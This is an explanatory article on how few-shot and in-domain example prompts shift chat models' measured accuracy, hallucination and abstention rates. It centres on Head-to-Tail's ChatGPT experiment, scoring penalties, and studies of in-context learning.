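# How example prompts change measured accuracy and hallucination in chat models

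## What a factuality score measures, and how a prompt can move it

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer many factual questions using information stored in their parameters during training. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Each score depends on both the model and the prompt, the text that the model receives before it replies. Adding a couple of example questions and answers to the prompt may lead the same model to give more correct answers. It may also lead to more wrong answers, because fewer of the model's replies are "I don't know". *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found both effects at once in ChatGPT when the example closely resembled the test question. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and on why the extra answers appeared. A prompt-robustness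 check repeats an evaluation under other reasonable prompts to see whether its conclusions hold.

The questions are closed-book, meaning the model has no search engine or supplied documents. A typical one is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). It comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The closed-book restriction lowers scores considerably. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set down to 1,000 cleaner questions. Models with tools got nearly all of them right, while the best model without tools got 55% right.

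A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the question but no worked examples. Sun and colleagues instruct the model to answer in as few words as possible, or to say "unsure", and then give the question. The format is still in use. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a prompt from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It contains the subject area, an instruction to give only the answer or admit ignorance, and a question about the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase.

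A few-shot prompt puts a few example questions and answers before the real question. In their two examples, Sun and colleagues gave the capital of China as "Beijing" and the capital of Wernythedia, a country that does not exist, as "unsure". The in-domain prompt keeps the Wernythedia example but replaces the China one with a question and answer from the same template as the test question. If the test question is who authored *Choke*, published in 1996, the replacement could be who authored *The Taming of the Shrew*, published in 2002, along with its answer.

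Papers use "in-domain" loosely. Sun and colleagues call an example in-domain if it shares the test question's template, although they also use "domain" for whole subject areas such as films and books. Other researchers call an example in-domain if it comes from the same dataset, or merely from the same subject. If the test question asks for a film's release year, an example about an actor's profession is in-domain by subject but not by template. The template sense is the narrowest, and results based on it may not apply to the others.

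### Three grades

Wei and colleagues use a ChatGPT model to grade each reply against a reference answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct reply contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it. An incorrect reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. A reply counts as not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. A reply that names Weghorst but hesitantly suggests that van Dijk scored too is incorrect, and advice to look it up online counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

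These grades yield three shares of all questions, which add up to 100%. Accuracy (A) is the share that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate (H) is the share that it answers wrongly. The abstention rate (M, for "missing") is the share on which it declines to answer or says it is unsure. A fourth figure, attempted accuracy, is the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly, or A / (A + H).

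The same reply can get different grades from different graders. For example, a reply might list three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters, one of them right, without choosing one. The original SimpleQA grader is instructed to mark this reply incorrect, which adds to H. Haas and colleagues moved it to not attempted, which adds to M. The judge in *Cortex* (2026) also uses three grades, and marks incomplete answers incorrect and very vague ones not attempted. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) added a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers such as "25" where the reference is 24.8.

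*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines "hallucination" differently, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Under this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, even though that answer is out of date by late 2024. H still counts the answer as wrong because it includes all errors, whatever their source.

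### When an answer is worth giving

Combining A and H into one number requires a penalty for wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention, and deducting a penalty for an error. If the penalty is λ (lambda), the score is A − λH.

The penalty determines when a model should answer. Take a question that it has probability p of getting right. Abstaining earns 0. Answering earns 1 with probability p and costs λ with probability 1 − p, so on average it earns p − λ(1 − p). This is above zero exactly when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, that is, when

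p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1 the model needs better than even odds, with λ = 3 better than 75%, and with λ = 9 better than 90%. With λ = 0, any chance at all is worth taking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove the corresponding result for right-or-wrong grading, under which abstaining is never the best response. They also checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Their version of the rule starts from the other end: pick a confidence level t, set the penalty at t / (1 − t), and, they propose, state both in the prompt. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

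Even if a model doesn't calculate any of this, researchers can describe its behaviour as if it had an answering threshold, a level of confidence above which it answers and below which it abstains.

A constructed example shows what the threshold does. Of 100 questions, a model has a 90% chance of being right on 40, a 50% chance on 30 and a 20% chance on the remaining 30. Assume for now that its confidence matches those chances. With a strict threshold, say 75%, it answers only the first 40. With a looser one, say 40%, it answers 70. Without any threshold it answers everything. The expected results are these:

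| Threshold | A | H | M | Attempted accuracy | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 36 | 4 | 60 | 90% | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| Looser | 51 | 19 | 30 | 73% | 51 | 32 | −6 |
| None | 57 | 43 | 0 | 57% | 57 | 14 | −72 |

The model has the same knowledge in every row, but the ranking depends on the penalty for errors, λ. With no penalty, answering everything scores highest. At λ = 3 the ranking is reversed. At λ = 1 the strict and looser thresholds tie, because answering a question with even odds of being right then adds nothing to the score on average. The looser threshold alone scores highest only for penalties between 0.25 and 1.

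Some benchmarks avoid choosing a penalty by reporting an F-score, the harmonic mean of A and attempted accuracy, but the F-score still implies one. Wei and colleagues point out that it always rewards a guess with better than even odds of being right. The break-even chance is usually below 50%, because it follows from the formula that it equals half the current F-score. In the constructed example, the F-score is highest with the looser threshold, at 60, compared with 51 for the strict threshold and 57 for none.

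Real models differ as much as the rows of the table do. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy by two percentage points, but falls to second if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points, with a correct answer worth one point.

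Attempted accuracy can also mislead. In Haas and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same attempted accuracy, 53.8% and 54.1%. But GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%, so their overall accuracies were 50.9% and 19.2%. If Claude mostly declined the questions it was less sure of, then GPT-5 matched it on a much larger and harder set. Jackson and colleagues, who use a penalty score with λ = 1, note that a model that abstained from every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested.

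### One name, three rates

Not every published "hallucination rate" is H. Sun and colleagues and OpenAI divide wrong answers by all questions. Jackson and colleagues divide them by the questions that the model did not get fully right, a group that includes partial answers and abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare agents, has a similar measure: it counts refusals among the incorrect responses and reports the share of these in which the model did not refuse. *KGHaluBench* (2026) takes abstentions out of the denominator, so that one of its rates covers attempted responses only. Applied to the constructed example, the three denominators give quite different pictures:

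| Wrong answers as a share of | Strict | Looser | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions (H) | 4% | 19% | 43% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 6% | 39% | 100% |
| Questions attempted | 10% | 27% | 43% |

The rate over questions not answered correctly can rise even when a new prompt improves accuracy and adds no errors. Suppose a better prompt turned 30 of the strict model's 60 abstentions into right answers and added no errors. H would stay at 4%, and errors as a share of attempts would fall from 10% to 6%. The rate over questions not answered correctly would rise from 6% to 12%, because the same number of errors would be divided by fewer questions.

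The gap is just as wide for current models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. Since the net score is A − H, the model was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Those wrong answers are about 69% of the questions it did not get right, and about 24% of the answers that were either right or wrong.

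### Three ways a prompt can act

A new prompt can change how often the model attempts an answer, help it interpret the question correctly and retrieve the fact, or distort its confidence.

A change in willingness moves the answering threshold but leaves the model's knowledge and confidence as they were. In the constructed example, going from the strict row to the looser one adds 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so A and H both rise. Attempted accuracy falls from 90% to 73% because the extra answers come from questions on which the model was less sure. Sun and colleagues saw both A and H rise for GPT-4 on questions about popular films when they told it to return its best guess instead of "unsure" and dropped the Wernythedia example, keeping the one about China. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) warn in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* that overly cautious instructions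 can have the opposite effect and make a model decline questions that it could have answered.

Examples that help a model understand a question or retrieve a fact produce a gain in a stronger sense. An example may show that the question calls for a year or a full name, and so help the model retrieve a fact it has stored but would otherwise have missed. If the model had been answering such questions wrongly, A rises, H falls by the same amount, M does not change and attempted accuracy rises.

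The pattern is messier if the model had been abstaining. Suppose the examples raise 15 of the 20% questions to 80%, and the threshold stays at 75%. The model now answers those 15, getting 12 right and 3 wrong, so the scores become A 48, H 7, M 45. H rises and attempted accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, even though the only change is better retrieval.

Distorted confidence is calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose the examples raise the model's confidence on the 50% questions to 80% but don't change how often it gets them right. With its threshold still at 75%, the model now answers those questions and scores A 51, H 19 and M 30, the same as it would with a lower threshold and accurate confidence. If its confidence instead rose to 80% only on the 20% questions, it would score A 42, H 28 and M 30, which is worse than it would do on 70 attempts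 with accurate confidence.

When A is plotted against H, lowering the threshold moves the model along a curve through the three rows of the first table. A change in willingness moves the model along this curve, and so does a rise in confidence that keeps the questions in the same order from surest to least sure. Better retrieval moves it above the curve, even in the case where attempted accuracy fell. At H = 7, the original curve reaches only A = 39, while the helped model reaches 48. Misplaced confidence moves the model below the curve. An evaluation that reports a single A and H for each prompt gives only two points, which are not enough to draw the curve.

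The effects can also cancel. Suppose all 30 of the 20% questions come from one template, and the new prompt contains an example of that template. For 15 of them, the example helps the model recall the fact, and its chance of answering correctly rises to 80%. For the other 15, the chance stays at 20%, but the model becomes just as confident. It answers all 30 and gets 12 + 3 = 15 right and 15 wrong. The totals are again 51, 19 and 30. A lower threshold, inflated confidence alone, and this mix of better recall and inflated confidence all produce the same A, H and M, so they also produce the same attempted accuracy and the same score at every λ.

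Researchers need other measurements to tell these cases apart. For example, they can require an answer to every question under both prompts, so that willingness to answer no longer affects the score. The original model, the model with the lower threshold and the one with inflated confidence would then each get 57 right, while the model that received real help would get 66.

To tell whether a model has a lower threshold for answering or inflated confidence, researchers need to measure its confidence directly. Wei and colleagues did this by asking models for a percentage alongside each answer, and by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. A model has a calibration error if it reports 80% confidence on questions it gets right half the time, whereas its threshold has dropped if it correctly reports 50% but now answers questions it used to abstain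 from. Both measurements are imperfect, because a request for a guess or a percentage is itself a new prompt, and GPT-4 still declined some questions after Sun and colleagues told it to guess.

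## One model, three prompts: the Head-to-Tail experiment

In a short robustness check, the Head-to-Tail study found that an in-domain example can increase both correct and wrong answers. Sun and colleagues at Meta Reality Labs wanted to know how many facts language models store, and whether they store fewer about obscure things than about famous ones. They ran their main tests with a single few-shot prompt, then tried two other prompts on one model to see how much the results depended on the prompt.

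The experiment used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of ChatGPT from early 2023. The figures already appear in the first version of the paper, which Sun and colleagues released in August 2023. Later versions added GPT-4 and Llama 2 to the main tests but not to this one. OpenAI shut the model down on 13 September 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page, so the result describes a system that has since been replaced.

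### Questions, popularity and grading

Sun and colleagues generated the benchmark's 18,171 questions from public databases. About half (9,132) come from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and the paper calls these the open domain. The rest cover films, books and academic publishing, with about 3,000 questions on each. Every question is written from a template and asks for one attribute of one thing. One film template asks for the profession of a person known for a particular film. For Tj Singh, known for *John Carter*, the correct answer was "Visual effects", but ChatGPT answered "Actor". Of the 423 templates, 393 are for DBpedia and only four are for books.

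To compare famous and obscure things, the researchers ranked the entries in each database by popularity, using votes for films, ratings for books, citations for articles, and the number of recorded facts for DBpedia entries. They then cut each ranking into a head, a torso and a tail that each hold a third of the total popularity. In their example, twelve items have scores of 8, 4, 2, 2 and eight 1s, totaling 24. The top item is the head, the next three are the torso, and the last eight are the tail. Real databases are far more lopsided. In the film database IMDb, the head has 767 titles, while the tail has about 7.5 million, or 99.94% of all titles. Since the benchmark takes roughly 6,000 questions from each part, famous things count for much more in its overall averages than their share of the entries.

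An empty reply or "unsure" counts as an abstention. ChatGPT graded the other replies itself, using a prompt with the question, a list of acceptable answers and eight worked examples. In the examples, "W Shakespeare" is correct for a book by William Shakespeare and Roma Gill, and "Roma Shakespeare" is incorrect. The researchers checked 840 graded answers by hand and agreed with the grader on 98%. Those answers came from all the models in the study, and the paper does not break the agreement down by prompt. That matters a little because an in-domain example also shows the model what form the answer should take, so some of the gain in accuracy could come from replies that match the reference better, with no change in what the model recalls.

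### One example swapped for another

All three prompts ask for brief answers and allow "unsure". They differ in their examples:

| Prompt | Example with an answer | Example answered "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | None |
| Few-shot | The capital of China | The capital of Wernythedia, an invented country |
| In-domain | A question from the test question's own template | The capital of Wernythedia |

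The few-shot and in-domain prompts give the cleaner comparison because they differ in only one example. The zero-shot prompt drops both examples and the "Question" and "Answer" labels, so a difference between its results and the few-shot results could come from either example or from the layout.

These are the results for all subject areas together. Sun and colleagues report A and H for each prompt, and the last two columns follow from them:

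| Part | Prompt | A | H | M | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Few-shot | 29.4 | 17.2 | 53.4 | 63.1% |
| Head | Zero-shot | 29.2 | 18.6 | 52.2 | 61.1% |
| Head | In-domain | 38.3 | 24.7 | 37.0 | 60.8% |
| Torso | Few-shot | 21.9 | 14.6 | 63.5 | 60.0% |
| Torso | Zero-shot | 22.8 | 16.7 | 60.5 | 57.7% |
| Torso | In-domain | 29.8 | 22.8 | 47.4 | 56.7% |
| Tail | Few-shot | 9.5 | 10.5 | 80.0 | 47.5% |
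| Tail | Zero-shot | 10.3 | 12.7 | 77.0 | 44.8% |
| Tail | In-domain | 15.4 | 20.2 | 64.4 | 43.3% |

When the in-domain example replaced the China one, ChatGPT's abstention rate fell by about 16 percentage points in each part. Accuracy (A) and hallucination (H) both rose in every part. Attempted accuracy fell by only two to four points, even though ChatGPT attempted 35% more head questions and 78% more tail questions.

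Averaged over the three parts, ChatGPT's accuracy (A) rose from 20.3% to 27.8% with a single in-domain example. GPT-4, a much stronger model, got 30.9% on the same benchmark with the few-shot prompt. The example therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the two models, although GPT-4 might have gained from an in-domain example too.

### How often the extra answers were right

The paper reports the rises in A and H but does not compare them. Their sum is the net increase in answers, and the rise in A divided by that sum is the share of the extra answers that were correct. For the head, that share is 8.9 / (8.9 + 7.5), or about 54%.

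The score is A − λH, so the switch improves it only if the penalty λ is below the break-even value, which is the rise in A divided by the rise in H.

| Few-shot to in-domain | Rise in A | Rise in H | Correct share of net added answers | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 8.9 | 7.5 | 54% | 1.19 |
| Torso | 7.9 | 8.2 | 49% | 0.96 |
| Tail | 5.9 | 9.7 | 38% | 0.61 |

For every 1,000 questions about obscure things, the in-domain example produced 59 more correct answers and 97 more wrong ones. That may suit someone who can easily check answers, such as a researcher looking for leads, but not someone for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. With λ = 1, which weights the two equally, the head score rises from 12.2 to 13.6, the torso score slips from 7.3 to 7.0, and the tail score falls from −1.0 to −4.8. A model that always said "unsure" would score 0, so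 it would beat both prompts on the tail, and at λ = 2 it would beat them on the head as well.

An F-score would not show this trade-off. Calculated from the formula, it rises by about seven points in every part, from 40 to 47 for the head, 32 to 39 for the torso, and 16 to 23 for the tail. When a model starts with a low F-score, extra guesses raise it even if three in five are wrong.

The in-domain prompt looks somewhat better when the baseline is the zero-shot prompt. The net added answers are then 60%, 53% and 40% correct, and the break-even penalties are 1.49, 1.15 and 0.68. For torso questions at λ = 1, the in-domain prompt scores slightly above the zero-shot prompt and slightly below the few-shot prompt, by margins small enough to be noise.

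Sun and colleagues kept the few-shot prompt as their standard because they wanted to measure what a model knows with confidence, and they judged that this prompt came closer to doing so. They also noted that the ranking of head, torso and tail was the same under all three prompts. The choice of prompt therefore affects the absolute scores but not the study's main conclusion that models know less about less popular things.

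### Why the totals cannot show which answers changed

The totals in the head row are consistent with very different changes on individual questions. ChatGPT may have stopped abstaining on 16.4% of the head questions and now answer 8.9% correctly and 7.5% incorrectly. But the example could also have changed answers that ChatGPT was already giving.

If the example corrected old errors on 5% of all head questions, the newly attempted questions would have to split into 3.9 points right and 12.5 wrong to reach the same totals, so only 24% of the new attempts would be correct. If it instead turned correct answers wrong on 5% of all head questions, the split would be 13.9 points right and 2.5 wrong, and 85% of the new attempts would be correct. With larger changes in either direction, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The 54% is therefore a net figure, which is enough to calculate the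 score but does not show what share of the new attempts were correct.

Researchers can settle this only by recording each question's grade under both prompts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for reasoning length instead of prompts. When the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new errors came from questions it had previously not attempted. For Grok-3 mini, 93.1% of the eliminated errors became abstentions. In those tests, changes in H came mostly from changes in whether the model attempted an answer. The same may be true of ChatGPT and the in-domain example.

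### More confidence or better recall?

Sun and colleagues suspect that the in-domain example boosts ChatGPT's confidence, so that it answers questions even where its "real confidence is not that high", but they did not measure confidence. Their explanation does not distinguish inflated confidence from a lower threshold for answering, and the two would look alike in these totals. The main alternative is that the example helped ChatGPT interpret the question or recall the answer.

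Two findings favour the authors' guess. The net added answers were correct less often than the answers ChatGPT gave under the few-shot prompt: 54% against 63% for the head, 49% against 60% for the torso, and 38% against 48% for the tail. This would be expected if the model had started answering questions it was less sure of. Models also seem to have something like an answering threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Google's Gemma 3 27B, when not told what threshold to use, was as likely to abstain as to answer at 38.6% confidence.

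Making a model more willing to answer can also raise accuracy by itself. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 for its best guess on questions about very popular films, A rose from 63.5% to 68.8%, H rose from 13.5% to 16.7%, and M fell from 22.9% to 14.6%. The new prompt contained no film example that could have helped with recall. However, the percentages are consistent with a set of only 96 questions, which would mean a net increase of just five correct answers and three wrong ones.

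Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* They gave nine open-weight models questions from the same sources with the same few-shot prompt, but changed how the models' answers were generated. When a model was about to reply "unsure", they excluded that option, along with blanks, short fragments and common function words. They then added the most likely remaining word fragment to the prompt and let the model continue from there. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on DBpedia questions rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for the head, from 8.7% to 18.1% for the torso, and from 6.0% to 12.7% for the tail. These gains are nearly as large as the gains from giving ChatGPT in-domain examples on DBpedia questions.

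So a model can respond "unsure" to a question that it would answer correctly if prevented from abstaining. But the effect of preventing abstention depends heavily on the model, since Mistral 7B gained only 0.2 points on head questions. Tao and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers the intervention added, so their results cannot show whether the tradeoff between correct and wrong answers resembles ChatGPT's.

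The case for better recall is strongest in the open domain, for which Sun and colleagues give separate figures. Since the open domain makes up almost exactly half of the benchmark, doubling the overall figure and subtracting the open-domain one gives an estimate for films, books and academic publishing together:

| Few-shot to in-domain | Open domain: rise in A / H | Correct share | Films, books, academics: rise in A / H | Correct share |
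|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 12.3 / 7.0 | 64% | 5.5 / 8.0 | 41% |
| Torso | 10.4 / 9.7 | 52% | 5.4 / 6.7 | 45% |
| Tail | 9.2 / 9.3 | 50% | 2.6 / 10.1 | 20% |

On open-domain head questions, the net added answers were correct slightly more often than the answers ChatGPT already gave (64% against 61%). A lower threshold for answering would not normally do this alone, because the extra answers should come from questions on which the model is less sure. It could happen if ChatGPT's confidence were a poor guide to its accuracy, or if the example made some questions easier. Many of DBpedia's 393 templates leave it unclear what kind of answer is wanted. One asks which era the philosopher Michael Oakeshott belonged to, and the reference answer is "20th-century philosophy". Someone who had seen another question of this type with its answer would know not to reply with a pair of dates.

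On the tail questions about films, books and academics, only about a fifth of the net added answers were correct. Here the example seems to have made ChatGPT more likely to answer, but not much better at finding the right answer. The overall averages combine these two different patterns.

Prompts could still improve recall in newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and checked whether it could supply the missing part. Then they asked plain questions about the same fact, with different phrasings and in both directions (for example, what a person founded and who founded that thing). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts from the passage, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer questions on about 25–33%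 of the facts. The models had therefore stored many of the answers they missed, but needed a better cue to recall them.

However, a Wikipedia passage is a much richer cue than a question about some other film or book. Calderon and colleagues make it plausible that a prompt can recover stored facts, but they did not test whether a single in-domain example is enough. Experiments that use many examples of the same relation are more relevant to that question.

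On this evidence, both effects probably influenced ChatGPT's answers, with better recall or interpretation contributing most on open-domain questions. Two further prompts would have helped to separate them. The first prompt would include an in-domain question answered "unsure". In the actual in-domain prompt, the question that resembles the test question always has an answer, while the "unsure" example asks about a country that doesn't exist. This pattern could have cued ChatGPT to answer questions like the test question. If the benefit remained when the in-domain question was answered "unsure", this cue would not explain it. The second prompt would require an answer to every question, with and without the in-domain example, so that willingness to answer could not affect the comparison.

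### The smaller checks

Sun and colleagues describe the few-shot and zero-shot results as very similar, which is fair overall. A differs by less than one point in every part, and H by about two at most. In the open domain, however, the zero-shot prompt raised H from 20.8% to 24.7% for the head, from 13.3% to 17.9% for the torso, and from 10.2% to 14.5% for the tail. For the tail, that means about two-fifths more wrong answers. By the same subtraction as before, H hardly changed in the other three subject areas, and for the head it fell by about a point. The overall averages look similar because they combine the open domain with three areas where the prompt made little difference.

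The researchers also removed the "unsure" option, which raised H by 13 percentage points on 150 questions they graded by hand. They do not report the change in A, so the share of added answers that were correct is unknown. The 13-point rise still helps in judging the effect of the in-domain example, which raised H by 7.5 to 9.7 points even with the instruction to say "unsure" in place. The comparison is rough because 13 points is only about 20 of the 150 questions.

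The experiment also tested whether ChatGPT would give the same answer twice. Across about 1,200 questions, its answer changed for 18% when the prompt asked for neither brevity nor "unsure", and for 4% when the prompt asked for brief answers. With the full few-shot prompt, the figure was 1%, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain much of the gap between prompts. Part of that stability comes from abstention, because ChatGPT said "unsure" or gave no answer on about two-thirds of the benchmark, and two replies of "unsure" count as the same answer. These figures also don't measure whether the repeated answers are right.

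Finally, they rewrote the film questions as sentences with a blank to fill in, so "What's the release year of Mr. & Mrs. Smith" became "The release year of Mr. & Mrs. Smith is _". This gave ChatGPT no new example, and accuracy moved by no more than half a point, far less than with the in-domain prompt. H fell from 11.5% to 8.9% for the head and from 16.6% to 14.3% for the torso, but rose from 11.8% to 12.6% for the tail. Rewording the questions therefore removed about a fifth of the wrong answers on popular films, even though accuracy barely changed.

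### How far the result carries

The experiment covers one model and one in-domain example at a time. Sun and colleagues do not say how they chose that example, and they did not repeat the test with a different one. Their results do not show whether more in-domain examples would add more correct answers, more errors, or neither. An example with an obscure answer might also work differently from one with a famous answer.

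The paper gives no error bars. With about 6,000 questions in each part, sampling error on a difference between two prompts would be at most about 1.7 points either way, so the main rises in A and H are much too large to be sampling noise. Some derived figures are less certain. For example, the torso's break-even penalty of 0.96 can't be distinguished from 1. Many questions also share a template, so they are not fully independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the 1.7-point estimate.

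The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly, because the model is unavailable and licensing restrictions keep Sun and colleagues from distributing their questions. They have released scripts that generate similar questions from the same databases, but the databases have since changed, the scripts draw a new random sample, and nobody checks the output by hand. For the open domain, the scripts also use new templates that the researchers drafted with Llama instead of ChatGPT. OpenAI scheduled the closest substitutes for the model, the version of GPT-4 in the study and the general gpt-3.5-turbo model, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Anyone could still run the three prompts on a current model with newly generated questions, which would be more useful now than a repeat on ChatGPT from 2023.

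No repeat of this kind appears to have been published on any model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), compares zero-shot and few-shot prompts on medical questions and finds a negligible change in how often models abstain. That result may not apply to open questions, because the medical questions are multiple choice and the model doesn't have to recall the answer unaided.

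Newer models may also treat the same instructions differently. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo still answered 6% of questions wrongly when explicitly told to abstain without good evidence, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made no such errors. This is a weak hint, because the difference is only three questions and some of the questions came with supplied evidence. If newer models do follow the instruction to say "unsure" more strictly, a single in-domain example might add fewer errors than it did for ChatGPT. It might also add fewer correct answers, if ChatGPT's gain came mainly from answering more readily.

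## Examples that show the model what is being asked

An in-domain example may help a model by showing what is being asked. The Head-to-Tail experiment could not isolate this effect because all of its prompts already contained a fully worded question. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) removed the question wording and kept only examples.

Their input is a list of subjects and answers that ends with a subject whose answer is missing, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". To continue the list correctly, a model has to work out that the numbers are birth years and then recall Einstein's, 1879. In general, the input for a relation such as birth year is

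x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x,

where each x is a subject, each y is its answer, and only spaces separate them. The researchers call this a zero-prompt estimator. The name is easy to confuse with "zero-shot", but the method uses many examples, 50 by default. They chose 50 after a trial on the birth years of Nobel laureates, in which accuracy rose and became more stable as the list grew.

### Two tests of the same facts

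Wu and colleagues tested their method on 12 relations, including capitals, official languages and software developers. They compared it with example-free prompts from earlier research. People had written some of these prompts, such as "The capital of [country] is", and a program had extracted the others from text. The four models tested, Mistral 7B, Llama 7B, Falcon 7B and Pythia 12B, were base models, which can continue a text but have not had the extra training that produces a chat assistant.

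In the open-ended test, the model writes a fixed number of tokens (words or word fragments) and is marked correct if the right answer appears anywhere in them. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers instead calculate the probability the model assigns to each of 100 possible answers and take the most probable one as its choice. The 99 wrong options are correct answers to the same question about other subjects, so a question about a birth date has 100 dates to choose from. A random guess would be right 1% of the time.

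| Input | Open-ended test | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-mined prompt | 32% | 50% |
| Human-written prompt | 45% | 71% |
| 50 examples, no wording | 61% | 78% |

The examples beat the human-written prompts by 16 points in the open-ended test but by only 7 points when the model chose from 100 options. The options already show what form the answer should take, so Wu and colleagues attribute the 7 points to a better understanding of the question. If that is right, a little over half of the open-ended gain came from answer format. This split is rough because choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer, and a point on one test may not equal a point on the other.

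The lead over the machine-mined prompts hardly shrinks, from 29 points to 28. Many of these prompts never state the question, and a model can work it out from 50 examples but not from a list of options. One prompt for capitals reads "[country] rock band from", and one for developers is just the product's name followed by "2008".

Neither test lets the model abstain, so every answer is either right or wrong. With 100 options, accuracy (A) rose from 71% to 78%, and hallucination (H) therefore fell from 29% to 22%. A greater willingness to answer can't explain that gain.

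The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the examples, because some of the human-written prompts are poor. One prompt for official languages is only "[country] is". The switch also changed two things at once by removing the wording and adding 50 examples. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, the researchers kept the examples and put wording back between each subject and its answer. The bare list did about as well as the worded versions, and better for some models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the examples, with the wording adding little once there are 50 of them.

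### Recognising a task and learning one

Earlier research had suggested that examples needn't be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples of tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points across 12 combinations of model and scoring method, including GPT-3. Other changes had larger effects. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly, and taking the example texts from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

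Their tasks were all classification or multiple choice, where a few labels can reveal what the task is. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used similar tasks to separate two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the general look of the inputs and answers, then relying on what the model learned in training. Task learning means working out from the example pairs which answer goes with which input.

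With random labels, a model can only recognize the task, because the pairs carry no information about which label goes with which input. To test learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols used consistently, for example 0 for every positive review and 1 for every negative one. Accuracy with random labels stayed about the same across model sizes and numbers of examples, while accuracy with the consistent symbols rose with both. For the largest models with 32 examples, accuracy was well above that with random labels. Min and colleagues' result therefore holds best for smaller models and short lists of examples.

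Some evidence suggests that task recognition and task learning depend on different parts of a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to separate attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Disabling the recognition heads made recognition collapse, while disabling the learning heads mainly lowered accuracy. In open-ended generation, signals from the learning heads mattered more.

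Wu and colleagues argue that worded prompts for facts rely on task recognition and bare lists on task learning. They illustrate this with the physicist Peter Grünberg, born in 1939. These are the continuations from Llama 2 7B:

| Examples before Grünberg's name | With "was born in" | Bare pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Munich in 1939 | Not shown |
| One correct | Not shown | 2007 |
| Several correct | 1939 | 1939 |
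| Several with wrong years | 1939 | 2007 |

("Several" means two examples with wording and four without.)

The model answered 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so it seems to have recalled a true fact about him in answer to the wrong question. A list of laureates and years could be about births or prizes, and only the pairs show which. Pairing Einstein with 1879 points to births, since his prize was the 1921 one. Wrong years match neither, so they leave it unclear which year is wanted. When the prompt includes "was born in", the wording makes this clear and the wrong years do no harm.

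That example covers one fact and one model, but a longer list shows the same weakness. Wu and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a list of 200 laureates and measured the probability it assigned to each correct birth year, given the entries before it. The average levelled off at about 85%. When they made 40 of the years wrong, the probabilities of the correct years nearby dropped sharply, although 40 invented people made little difference.

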